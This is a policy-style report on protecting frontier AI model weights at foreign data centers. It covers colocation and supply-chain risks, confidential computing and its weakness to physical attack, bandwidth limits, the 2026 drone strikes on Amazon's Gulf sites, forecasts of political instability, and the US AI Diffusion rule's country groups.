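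### Who owns, runs and shares the building

Several companies can have some control over one site. One may own the building, another may operate it and a third may own the machines, while the developer owns only the weights on them. Other firms repair the cooling and supply parts. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies building data centers in the United States, raises questions that also apply abroad: where the equipment comes from, who can see or control the systems the site depends on, and who can access the computers.

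The developer's choice is usually between a building that its cloud provider runs for itself and some form of colocation.

| Arrangement | Who controls entry | Who else works there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building that a cloud provider owns and uses alone | The cloud provider | Its own staff and contractors | One company's staff can reach every machine |
| Private hall in a colocation building | The landlord at the entrance, the tenant at the hall | The landlord's staff, and other tenants in shared areas | The hall depends on shared power, cooling and network rooms |
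| Racks on a shared floor | The landlord | Other tenants and their contractors | Strangers work within reach of the machines |

In a colocation facility, the operator and its customers share responsibility for security. Equinix's *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (2025), for example, explains that Equinix protects the building and its environment, while customers handle other parts of the work. A developer renting space there can encrypt its disks but doesn't hire the guards. If the developer uses a cloud provider's own building instead, it can hold one company responsible for both disk encryption and guards.

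Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that colocation gives Chinese intelligence an easy way into data centers. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department. They say colocation accounts for more than 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, but cite no study for either figure. They write that an American company could be training its best model inches from a Chinese tenant, and that landlords rarely advertise who their other tenants are. They give no example of anyone stealing weights this way.

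Spying by someone at a neighboring rack is probably less of a danger at large sites. An industry adviser quoted by Informa Connect says a typical business tenant might lease a whole hall of 2 to 4 megawatts and control it fully. A rack of current AI chips can draw 100 kilowatts or more, so a 4-megawatt hall holds at most about 40 racks, and a developer with many users will fill entire halls. The same adviser says 90 percent of new capacity is in campuses of 200 megawatts to 1 gigawatt, mostly for the largest cloud companies.

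Small sites are more worrying, because a developer that needs only a few racks in a minor market may have to share a floor with other tenants. Space is also scarce (the adviser puts vacancy in the United States at about 2 percent), so it is harder for a developer to reject a building over its other tenants.

A data center in a safe country can still have a tenant that poses a security risk. Newsbeast's *Ψηφιακός πόλεμος δισεκατομμυρίων για «τα μάτια» των data centers*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that several lenders backed away from data center projects in Finland and Norway in 2026 because the main tenant was ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance insisted that no American bank help finance the Norwegian project. The lenders were worried about personal data and relations with Beijing, and nobody mentioned model weights. But a developer that rented space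 in either building would share it with a tenant whose parent company must assist China's intelligence agencies. Before signing a lease, a developer should ask for the tenant list and for the right to leave if the list changes.

A data center with one owner can still run many customers' work on the same machines. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the American standards agency NIST, notes that operators may divide a single AI chip among several customers. If the operator doesn't clear the chip's memory properly, the next customer may find data left by the previous one. Lava Labs, a security group whose list of risks SecurityWeek reported in July 2026, points out that systems designed for trusted operators now serve unrelated customers side by side. A developer can avoid most of this risk by renting whole machines.

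Security also depends on remote administrators. Most servers contain a small management processor that lets staff remotely restart the machine or change its basic software, independently of the main operating system. If the operator has outsourced this work, the people with the deepest access may be in a third country, and an assessor who examines only the building will miss them.

### Builders, repairers and parts

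The best-known case of a suspected security risk from a building's contractors is the African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, which Chinese firms built. Le Monde reported, as Baker Institute (2025) recounts, that in January 2017 the African Union's technical staff noticed that the servers were unusually busy between midnight and 2 a.m., and that investigators found they were sending large amounts of data to Shanghai every night. Inspectors later found hidden microphones under desks. China denied the accusation. If Le Monde was right, Ethiopia's government had nothing to do with the theft, and no rating of Ethiopia would have predicted it.

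Once a facility is built, the danger comes from maintenance. Shah and Feldman write that short-term local contractors often do routine server swaps, and that a technician with regular access could plant a device or replace a part with an altered one. They think this could happen anywhere but would be much easier overseas.

The risk from a data center's parts depends less on the country. A data center in Oslo and one in Johor may buy the same cooling pumps from the same Chinese factory. Guo and Tomlinson rank tampering with firmware, the software built into components, among the most significant threats to AI data centers because it can survive a full reinstall of the operating system. An operator can reduce the danger by inspecting parts and buying from several suppliers, and can do so in any country where customs officers don't hold the shipments.

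Staying in the developer's home country doesn't remove these problems. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that concluded that all the large AI data centers then being built in the United States were vulnerable too.

### Encrypted storage with the keys abroad

The cheapest way to protect weights stored at a foreign site is to encrypt them and keep the key in another country. Anyone who steals the disks or orders the operator to hand over files then gets nothing usable.

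Keeping the decryption key elsewhere also gives the developer some control over a site it can no longer trust. Whenever a machine restarts, it must request the key again, and the developer can refuse. If soldiers cut the power before they enter, the machines lose the contents of their memory and the soldiers get only encrypted disks.

But a machine that is already serving the model holds usable weights in memory for as long as it runs, which may be weeks. Withdrawing the key during that time doesn't protect those weights, because the machine has already used it to decrypt them.

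### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to prevent a machine's operator from reading the data on it, using hardware that keeps the data encrypted in memory during use.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on a recent generation of AI chips. The main processor and the AI chip both start in a protected state. The hardware then produces a signed record of the software it has loaded, and a person or system elsewhere checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, a step called attestation. The AI chip releases its session keys only if this check succeeds. From then on, the hardware protects the weights in memory and on the links between chips.

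A developer can store the weights encrypted and send the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. This should prevent an administrator, a hacker who has taken over the operator's software, or another tenant on the same machine from copying the weights. It also makes an order for technical help less effective, since the operator has no readable copy to hand over.

Developers can already buy confidential computing. The security company Irregular, which published a white paper on the subject with Anthropic, describes a future in which no party to a cloud AI service has to trust another with its secrets. If that were true today, a developer could store weights in a building whose owner it distrusted.

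### When the attacker holds the machine

In research published since 2025, several teams found ways to extract protected secrets from Intel and AMD systems with physical access to the machine. The title of one paper calls its method low-cost. According to SecurityWeek, the most recent of the 2025 attacks affects both companies' latest products and also breaks Nvidia's attestation, which relies on those processors.

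These results are solid. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, cites two of the papers as published in the proceedings of the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading peer-reviewed conference. It also cites a 2026 paper describing a software-only attack on an older generation of AMD chips.

The manufacturers don't dispute the findings. Intel (2025) replied that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD said the same of its own system and had no plans to provide a fix. The researchers suggested protective software changes but expected them to be expensive. In October 2025 there was no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside a laboratory.

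Excluding physical attacks leaves out the main danger to weights in a country the developer doesn't trust, though it is reasonable for a product that protects a bank's records from a curious administrator in Virginia. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that the weakness will probably remain in current machines, because a fix requires new hardware and waiting for that isn't realistic as of 2026. In the meantime, he argues, security now requires that someone trustworthy manage the machine.

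Forged attestation makes the problem worse, because a thief doesn't need to enter the developer's site. On some systems, a thief who has compromised his own machine could present it as one of the operator's, and the developer's key server might send it the key. Sakurai proposes that the organization managing each machine sign a certificate for its unique processor number, which the developer then checks along with the attestation. The extra check took only about 5 milliseconds on the Intel systems he tested. Intel has proposed a similar certificate of ownership, and AMD lets cloud providers use a special key for the same purpose.

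These certificates all show who manages a machine, but not whether the manager is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines. If a host state controls the operator, the certificate will still be genuine. Confidential computing therefore helps most in a building whose operator the developer already trusts, although developers need it more where they don't trust the operator.

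### Limiting what can leave

Large size is one of the few things that make weights easier to protect than other secrets. If the site's outgoing connection is slow enough, an intruder who reaches the weights still needs a long time to send them out.

Suppose that the weights take up 2 terabytes and that the site can send out at most 10 megabits a second. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, so

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 1,600,000 seconds ≈ 18.5 days

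Over an ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits a second, the same theft would take 27 minutes. The slow line also carries the model's answers, so a thief who used all of it would stop the service. Using only a tenth of it to avoid attention would take 185 days. Sending data for only two hours a night, as the servers in Addis Ababa reportedly did, would take 222 nights even at full speed. A thief who accepted a compressed copy half the size would need half as long.

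The limit is practical because text needs little bandwidth. A fragment of a word takes about four bytes, so a line carrying 10 megabits a second can send roughly 310,000 fragments a second. That is enough to serve about 6,250 people at once if each receives 50 fragments a second. Images and video would need far more bandwidth.

A popular model has many more users than that. Serving a million people at once would take 160 such lines, and an intruder who controlled all of them could send a different part of the weights down each and finish in less than three hours. How well the limit works therefore depends on how well the operator separates the groups of machines behind each line. If one administrator account can reach all 160 groups, an intruder who takes over that account has, in effect, a single line that is 160 times as fast.

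Guo and Tomlinson mention rate limits on outgoing gateways as an option for high-security sites. Thiergart and colleagues go further in their draft SL5 standard. They want a physical limit on bandwidth that still holds if every other protection fails. A software limit is weaker because whoever takes over the network can change it.

Both kinds of limit mainly protect against remote hackers and lone insiders, so they reduce the risk that is the same in every country more than the risk that location adds. They don't stop a host state that can install its own cable, or a person who carries a disk out of the building, though encryption should make the disk useless.

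### Detecting tampering

Tamper detection ranges from seals and door alarms to sensors inside a chip. It matters because the other protections fail when someone works on the hardware undisturbed. Thiergart and colleagues would require sensors at every entry point. They would also require guards to respond within five minutes where sensitive material is in the open, or 15 minutes where it is locked away. They also want tamper protection in the AI chips themselves, wherever data is unencrypted during computation.

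An alarm's usefulness depends on who responds to it. A five-minute response may well be enough to stop a burglar, but guards will probably let in someone who has a warrant. Where the host state is a concern, the alarm should go to the developer's staff abroad, and the machines should erase the weights from memory without waiting for anyone on site. The developer should check beforehand that local law allows this.

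Automatic erasure also means that a false alarm would interrupt service until the machines had reloaded the weights, and an attacker who only wanted to cause an outage could trigger an erasure on purpose. Accepting the risk of outages in exchange for protection against theft is a fairly good trade for a serving site, because its copy of the weights is replaceable.

### Designs for the most secure sites

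Thiergart and colleagues describe what a complete SL5 system might look like. All the machines that handle the weights sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated area within a single building that runs only software the developer has tested and signed. The surrounding network has no connection to the internet. Two authorized people must be in the secure rooms at all times. The rooms follow the US government's construction rules for spaces that hold intelligence secrets and are shielded to keep signals from leaking out.

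That system is for developing models and using them inside the company. A network with no outside connection can't serve customers in Jakarta.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) covers the harder case of a site that runs a model to answer questions. Its design has three main elements. The first is strict partitioning, so that breaking into one part of the system doesn't give access to the rest. The second is a set of one-way links between the parts, called data diodes. A diode's hardware can pass data in only one direction, so an intruder can't reverse it by changing a setting. The third is formal verification of the rules for exchanges between parts, which means engineers have proved mathematically that the rules do exactly what the specification says.

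Formal verification can prove that a chip's design matches its specification, but not that the specification anticipated every attack or that the factory followed the design.

RAND says that operators can build such sites today with proven technology, although in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Both can be true because the new design gives up much of what makes an ordinary data center useful, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that changes its models and serving software every few weeks couldn't easily run its main business from such a site. RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so presumably nobody has a working site yet.

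The SL5 draft has bigger gaps. Thiergart and colleagues find that today's commercial AI chips fall short of what the draft requires, and they warn that new hardware security features take years to develop. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without a government's help. At a foreign site, the government best placed to help may be the attacker.

### How secure sites are now

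Developers rarely say which level they have reached. Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated in a May 2025 talk that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. She leads the effort to reach SL5 and works with security staff at these companies, so she is better placed than most to know. However, she called this her own estimate, and it is now about 18 months old.

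*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the American think tank IAPS, reaches a similar view. It draws on interviews and written input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It finds that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced state attackers, and that those outside the West will be especially vulnerable. It lists the most neglected attack techniques as reading signals that leak from equipment, tampering with hardware before installation, and moving weights out unnoticed. Brass-Gershovich, who co-wrote the report, also wrote RAND's report on algorithmic insights, so the two shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

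IAPS also explains that companies underinvest in security because a developer that loses its weights doesn't bear the resulting harm to national security or to its competitors. The report recommends a security standard for AI data centers, public money for neglected research, sharing of incident reports between companies and governments, and moving the supply of key parts out of China. It adds that security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start than to install later, which puts a developer that rents an existing building abroad at a disadvantage.

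Guo and Tomlinson wrote in July 2026 that there were no established standards specifically for AI data centers, and their draft covers only the computing systems. The building, the staff, the power and cooling controls and the supply chain vary most between countries, but the draft leaves them to a separate project. The Foundation for American Innovation limited its review of standards to training sites with one owner and one tenant, and warned that the problem is much more complicated for other kinds of ownership and for sites that serve models to users.

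A developer choosing a foreign site today should assume the building will meet about SL3, perhaps with a few SL4 measures. That isn't enough to protect against a standard operation by a capable intelligence service.

### Whether good engineering makes location irrelevant

The argument that a secure facility makes up for a risky country is that if the weights are readable only inside a chip, and the chip outputs only the model's answers, the host country doesn't matter. A developer could then serve its best model from anywhere and wouldn't need a table of country risks.

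A secure facility can almost fully make up for a risky country against remote attackers, since location never mattered much to them. Research on confidential computing gives strong reason to think it can't do the same against someone in the building, because the protection fails once a person has physical access to the machine. Security then depends on who can get that access, which the host state ultimately decides. Future chips may resist physical attack much better, but the host state could still detain technicians or block the delivery of replacement hardware.

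A facility can do much more about some country risks than others.

| Risk that depends on the country | What a good facility can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and foreign spies | A lot: a dedicated building, controlled entry, encrypted disks | The most capable states |
| Bribed guards and technicians | A lot: approval from abroad, no readable copies for staff | Groups that include a remote administrator |
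| Untrustworthy neighbors and contractors | Almost everything, by using a dedicated site with permanent staff | Parts that someone altered before delivery |
| Staff under pressure from the host state | Some: fewer people with access, and an approver abroad | Threats against everyone on site |
| Orders to disclose data or give secret help | Some: the operator has no keys | Orders to let officers work on the machines |
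| Open seizure by the host state | A little: erasure on alarm, keys withheld at restart | Machines that officers take while running |
| War, blackouts and a change of government | Very little for secrecy beyond erasing the weights | Loss of the site |

A secure facility can usually do no more against the host state than prevent it from taking the weights covertly. If no single employee can copy the weights and the operator has no keys, officials have to send people into the building, and the developer is more likely to find out. A government that cares about foreign investment may decide against doing so, but one that has already broken with the developer's home country has little reason to hold back.

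An example with invented numbers shows how an excellent facility affects the choice between countries. Suppose the local theft rate in a safe country is 0.5 percent a year, with 0.4 points from thieves and foreign services and 0.1 from the host state. In a risky country it is 5 percent, with 3 points from thieves and foreign services and 2 from the host state. If the facility removes nine-tenths of the risk from thieves and foreign services but none of the risk from the host state, the rates fall to 0.14 percent in the safe country and 2.3 percent in the risky one.

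The secure facility was worth building because it more than halved the risk in the more dangerous country and narrowed the gap between the two countries from 4.5 points to about 2.2. But that country is now about 16 times as dangerous as the safer one, up from ten times. The host state now accounts for 87 percent of the risk there, up from 40 percent, so the remaining risk depends mostly on that government's intentions.

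## War and political instability

War and political instability can affect a data center in four ways. A missile strike or other attack can destroy it even if it is well guarded, the operator can lose control of it during an evacuation or coup, a government with different loyalties can suddenly take power, or the police can stop working. Destruction mainly reduces the developer's computing capacity, while the other three can lead directly to theft of the weights.

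### From instability to theft

An evacuation leaves machines running with fewer people to watch them. Foreign engineers usually leave first, and local staff may have to face soldiers on their own, as data center employees did in Myanmar in 2021. People evacuating in a hurry also leave equipment and documents behind. When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, they captured devices that American forces had used to identify Afghans by their fingerprints and irises. Staff at the US embassy in Tehran shredded secret papers as militants seized the building in 1979, but Iranians pieced many of the papers back together and published them.

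Weights are easier to destroy than paper, because cutting the power clears them from memory and leaves only the encrypted copy on disk. Ensuring that this happens is harder, since a developer that plans to send the order from abroad may find the cables cut when it needs them. It would be safer for each machine to erase the weights unless it regularly receives new permission from abroad, say every hour, so that a lost connection triggers the erasure. This would disrupt service little, since a data center that is cut off can serve local customers at best.

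Iran's 1979 revolution also shows the danger of a new government with new loyalties. The United States had delivered 79 F-14 fighters, then among its most advanced aircraft, to the Shah, and a government hostile to Washington inherited them. A new government would also inherit surveillance laws and licensing powers, so it might be able to enter a data center legally. An election can change a country's loyalties too, but it usually gives the developer months of warning.

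When policing breaks down, ordinary looters can get into a data center. After the guards left Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site in April 2003, looters emptied uranium out of drums so that people could store water in the drums. Looters at a data center would probably want copper and servers and not know what was on the disks. But a foreign intelligence service could follow them in, or buy the disks afterwards.

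Destruction can also lead to theft, though less directly, because fire crews, salvage workers and repair contractors have to enter a damaged building before anyone has time to vet them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defense think tank.

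Amazon first said that falling "objects" had caused sparks and a fire. In a later post, quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026), it attributed the damage to drones and said the one in Bahrain had struck near its building. According to Fortune (2026), the company listed structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting.

Kahn (2026) wrote in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles had struck all three sites, but Amazon reported only a near miss in Bahrain. Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region.

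Yet Bahrain was the site that Iran's Fars News Agency named, saying Iran had targeted the data center deliberately to identify how such sites support the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Amazon declined to comment. Kahn notes that the US military runs some work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

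RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the Emirati sites, but highly unlikely that it knew whether they were used for military work. It suggests that Iran also wanted to harm Gulf states and American companies and to disrupt daily life. If RUSI is right, a developer that sells its model to one country's armed forces may make data centers that serve only civilians more attractive targets.

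The damage in Bahrain got worse over the following weeks. The National's *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network* (2026) reports two disruptions there in March and a hit in April on another of the region's availability zones, which are clusters of data centers that can take over from one another. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*.

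In April Iran's armed forces also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt AI site that OpenAI and its partners are developing in Abu Dhabi. The site is the first phase of a five-gigawatt campus announced in May 2025. The video included a map of the site, whose location was not publicly known. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack in the war.

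A ceasefire agreed in June soon collapsed. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of its three zones in the UAE. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. Amazon said it had exhausted every option for restoring the data of those who hadn't left Bahrain in time, as The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports. Backup zones protect against separate accidents, but in Bahrain a single enemy caused damage in more than one zone.

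Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened cables, data centers and AI facilities in October, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). In a CNN interview at the end of November, he again threatened to attack data centers if the White House orders new strikes (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He named no specific sites. American forces have continued to strike Iranian targets periodically in recent months, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

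None of these accounts mentions stolen data or weights, but this is only weak evidence that nothing was taken, because emergency crews had to enter at least one of the sites. Amazon described the lost data as inaccessible, and a drone strike can't itself copy files. It is unclear whether the damaged buildings held any frontier weights.

### Protecting a building from the air

Most data center security is designed to stop intruders on foot. Kahn describes fences, controlled entry and cameras, which don't stop a drone. Cooling units, generators and turbines are often outdoors, so an attacker can shut down a site without damaging the servers.

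The UAE is revising its plans for the five-gigawatt campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. The Straits Times reports that the later phases will probably spread across several locations. Officials are considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data inside mountains. Other likely measures include blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, jamming equipment, and interceptors for drones and missiles. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

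Building underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, according to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026). The electricity supply is much harder to bury than the servers. At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

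Protection against bombs can raise or lower the risk of theft. An underground building with one guarded entrance is harder to bomb and harder to break into. But spreading a campus over five locations gives a thief five sets of guards, technicians and deliveries to exploit. The host country's armed forces would normally run the air defenses, so its soldiers would be stationed next to the site and could be the first to enter it in a coup.

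Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that the Gulf can defend its AI data centers. By the figures he gives, 253 of the 5,208 drones that Iran had launched by 6 May got through, along with 150 of its 2,201 ballistic missiles. Defenders therefore stopped about 95 percent of the drones, which is impressive for a whole region but less reassuring for one building. If an attacker sends ten drones at a site and each has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

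1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

With 20 drones, the chance that at least one gets through is 64 percent. This assumes that the site has only average protection and that each drone's chance of getting through is independent of the others. Dedicated defenses could lower the overall chance, while a swarm large enough to exhaust the interceptors could raise it.

### Whether the strikes undid the case for the Gulf

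RUSI argues that the strikes damage the Gulf states' reputation as a peaceful place to invest and give technology companies a reason to stay away, though it warns against hasty conclusions. The opening of a more pessimistic *Wall Street Journal* article, which BenLurkin (2026) reposted as *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, describes a huge new risk for American companies and reports that in September OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus.

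Higher insurance and security costs could also push companies toward Singapore or India, according to *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, Tiền Phong's summary of an article in *Responsible Statecraft*. The summary adds that Gulf states require sensitive data to stay within their borders, which makes it harder for customers to move the data somewhere safer in a crisis.

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, thinks it is wrong to declare the Gulf's AI plans over. He argues that the war has left the region's three main advantages intact. Its governments can spend $30 billion to $50 billion on a single gigawatt of computing and wait decades for a return, its energy is cheap, and it is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. A signal's round trip from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to the Gulf, compared with 150 to 200 to the American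 East Coast.

Semafor made a similar case less than three weeks after the first strikes. It cited the research firm DC Byte, which found that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers and that companies had successfully rerouted major workloads. (Another firm, Arizton, counts only about 115 data centers, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*.)

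Semafor's evidence looks weaker now because it came before the April attack and before Amazon gave up on restoring some customers' data. Soliman's prediction has held up better so far. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI had signed several new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services. However, Soliman notes that Gulf governments often put up the capital, which reduces the risk to American companies, so the companies' willingness to continue is limited evidence that the sites are safe. Being close to users is also only a small advantage for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer.

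Both sides are mostly arguing about computing capacity. The risk of theft depends more on the Emirati government's control over its territory and police, which nine months of war do not appear to have weakened. The strikes are a good reason for a developer not to depend on one Gulf region for its service, but they had much less effect on how easily someone could steal weights there.

### How researchers forecast instability

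The best-known model of political instability comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of academics. Jack Goldstone and colleagues published it in 2010. It covers civil wars, genocides and sharp turns away from democracy that began between 1955 and 2003. The researchers matched each case with three countries from the same region that had stayed stable at the time, and looked for differences between them two years before the crisis.

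One model for forecasting political crises used only four factors: the type of government, infant mortality, armed conflict in several neighboring countries, and state discrimination against minorities. The type of government mattered most. Partial democracies split between hostile factions were the least stable, with odds of a crisis about 30 times those of full autocracies if the other factors were equal. The model separated countries heading for a crisis from stable ones with just over 80 percent accuracy.

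This model would probably have rated the UAE as safe in early 2026, because the country is an autocracy with low infant mortality. That rating would have been correct by the model's definition, which covers crises inside a country but not attacks by another state. An assessor has to judge the risk of foreign attack separately, based on the host's enemies, its alliances and any military bases near the site.

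VIEWS, a system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in armed conflict for each month up to three years ahead. It combines many statistical models that use data such as past violence, political institutions and economic conditions, and it updates its forecasts every month. It covers countries worldwide and also makes forecasts for squares about 55 kilometers wide in Africa and the Middle East. Its accuracy can't be summarized as a single percentage because it predicts numbers of deaths, but its developers found that it tracks long-running violence well.

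New conflicts are much harder to predict. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, who built another forecasting system using millions of news articles, call outbreaks in previously peaceful countries the "hard problem". Recent violence is one of the best predictors of more violence, and these countries have none. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for peaceful countries, where developers mostly want to put data centers.

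### What a warning is worth

Even an accurate model gives mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose that a crisis begins in 2 percent of countries each year, and that a model correctly flags 80 percent of those countries and correctly clears 80 percent of the others. Among 1,000 yearly forecasts, 20 would be for countries heading for a crisis, and the model would flag 16 of them. It would also flag 196 of the 980 that stay stable. The chance that a flagged country has a crisis is therefore

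16 ÷ (16 + 196) ≈ 7.5 percent

Goldstone and colleagues tested their model on a sample with three stable countries for each crisis, which makes its flags look more reliable than they would be in the real world. If a model correctly classified 80 percent of crises and 80 percent of stable countries, 57 percent of the countries it flagged in that sample would have a crisis. In the real world, where crises are rarer, only 28 percent of flagged countries would have one, even if the model classified 95 percent of each group correctly.

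A flagged country is still about 15 times as likely to have a crisis as a cleared one. The model would miss four crises among the 788 forecasts it cleared, or about 0.5 percent. But a developer that closed its site in every flagged country would close about 12 sites unnecessarily for each justified closure. A flag alone justifies modest precautions, such as testing automatic erasure, keeping the newest model out of the country and preparing to withdraw quickly, but closing a site should require more specific evidence.

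An assessor can estimate how often a crisis would lead to theft and add the resulting risk to the local theft rate. If one crisis in ten led to theft (an invented figure), instability would add 0.75 percentage points a year in a flagged country and 0.05 in a cleared one. In the earlier example of a safe country with a local rate of 0.5 percent, adding the flagged-country figure would more than double the rate.

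### South Korea's six hours of martial law

Cloud providers serve Claude in South Korea, which the Economist Intelligence Unit rated a full democracy in its index for 2023. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law. Soldiers entered the National Assembly, but lawmakers also got in and, about two and a half hours after the declaration, voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

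Soldiers also went to the National Election Commission, the first arriving within minutes of the declaration. They took the phones of staff on duty and photographed the servers. Yoon's defense minister said he had sent them because of claims of election fraud. Soldiers had therefore reached a government server room before parliament could meet, even in a country with a good rating. If they had wanted a company's weights and found them in readable form, six hours would have been more than enough time to copy them.

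The task force's model counts only lasting changes of regime, so a forecast of stability for South Korea would have counted as correct. That is reasonable for a model of regime survival. Parliament impeached Yoon within two weeks, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. But weights copied on the night of martial law would have been gone long before the court ruled. A stable rating means that a country's institutions will probably recover from a crisis, but a developer also needs its weights to stay secure during the crisis.

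One failed attempt also doesn't show that South Korea's rating was too generous, because unlikely events do happen. If 20 stable countries each have an independent 0.5 percent chance of a crisis every year, there is a 39 percent chance that at least one of them has a crisis within five years. A developer with sites in all 20 should set up automatic erasure at every site, because it can't tell in advance which country will have a crisis.

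## How governments have ranked countries for storing weights

The US government is the only one known to have published a list that sorts countries by whether a developer may send frontier model weights there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, published the list in the last week of the Biden administration as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. The bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it removed most of the rule in November 2026.

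The list mostly reflected alliances and how well governments keep American technology from reaching China, though an assessor could easily mistake it for a ranking of how safe weights would be in each country.

### The weights the rule covered

The rule added an entry, ECCN 4E091, to the American list of goods and technology that need an export license. The entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers don't publish the weights) trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. An operation is one step of arithmetic. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take just under four months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

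A company needed a license, or an exception, to send these weights to any foreign country. The rule also covered foreign developers if they had trained the model on chips subject to American export controls. Customers anywhere could still use a model over the internet without a license.

The bureau used the amount of training as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because companies already stored the weights of smaller models worldwide. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would need to steal a model if they could download a better one. In mid-2026, American government evaluators put leading Chinese open models about six to eight months behind the American frontier, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. By those estimates, the rule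 would have covered a frontier model for less than a year.

### Three groups of countries

The favored group had 18 members besides the United States: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The barred group consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Iraq, Cambodia and Nicaragua among them. Every other country was in the middle group.

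| Group | Weights sent to a local company | Weights an American company stores there itself |
|---|---|---|
| Favored (18 countries) | No license if the storage site meets the security conditions | No license if the site meets the security conditions |
| Middle (for example India, Poland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) | License needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it | No license if the site meets the security conditions |
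| Barred (Macau and countries under an arms embargo) | License needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it | License needed, and the bureau would normally refuse it |

The first two rows of the last column are the same for an American developer. The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let any company headquartered in the United States or a favored country store weights anywhere outside the barred group without a license. Anthropic could have kept a copy in Kuala Lumpur on the same terms as in London. A Malaysian company would have needed a license to receive the same copy, and probably wouldn't have got one.

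For weights, the rule mainly sorted companies by where they and their parent companies had their headquarters. Anthropic's ownership rule for customers is based on similar reasoning. Only the barred group reflected a firm judgment about the host country.

The security conditions applied to the building, which had to comply with three paragraphs of the bureau's guidelines for data centers seeking trusted status, whether or not it had that status. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau described the conditions as protection for places with a heightened risk of diversion, meaning that technology ends up with someone who isn't allowed to have it. But as worded, the license exception also required them in favored countries, which was sensible because a technician there could also be bribed to copy weights.

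The conditions were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest of the rule. The government abandoned the rule before then, so no developer had to show that a foreign site met the conditions, and an assessor can't look up which sites would have passed.

The rule also deliberately left out any risk tied to an employee's nationality. A company from the United States or a favored country needed no license to give its own foreign employees access to the weights.

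### Limits that suit chips better than weights

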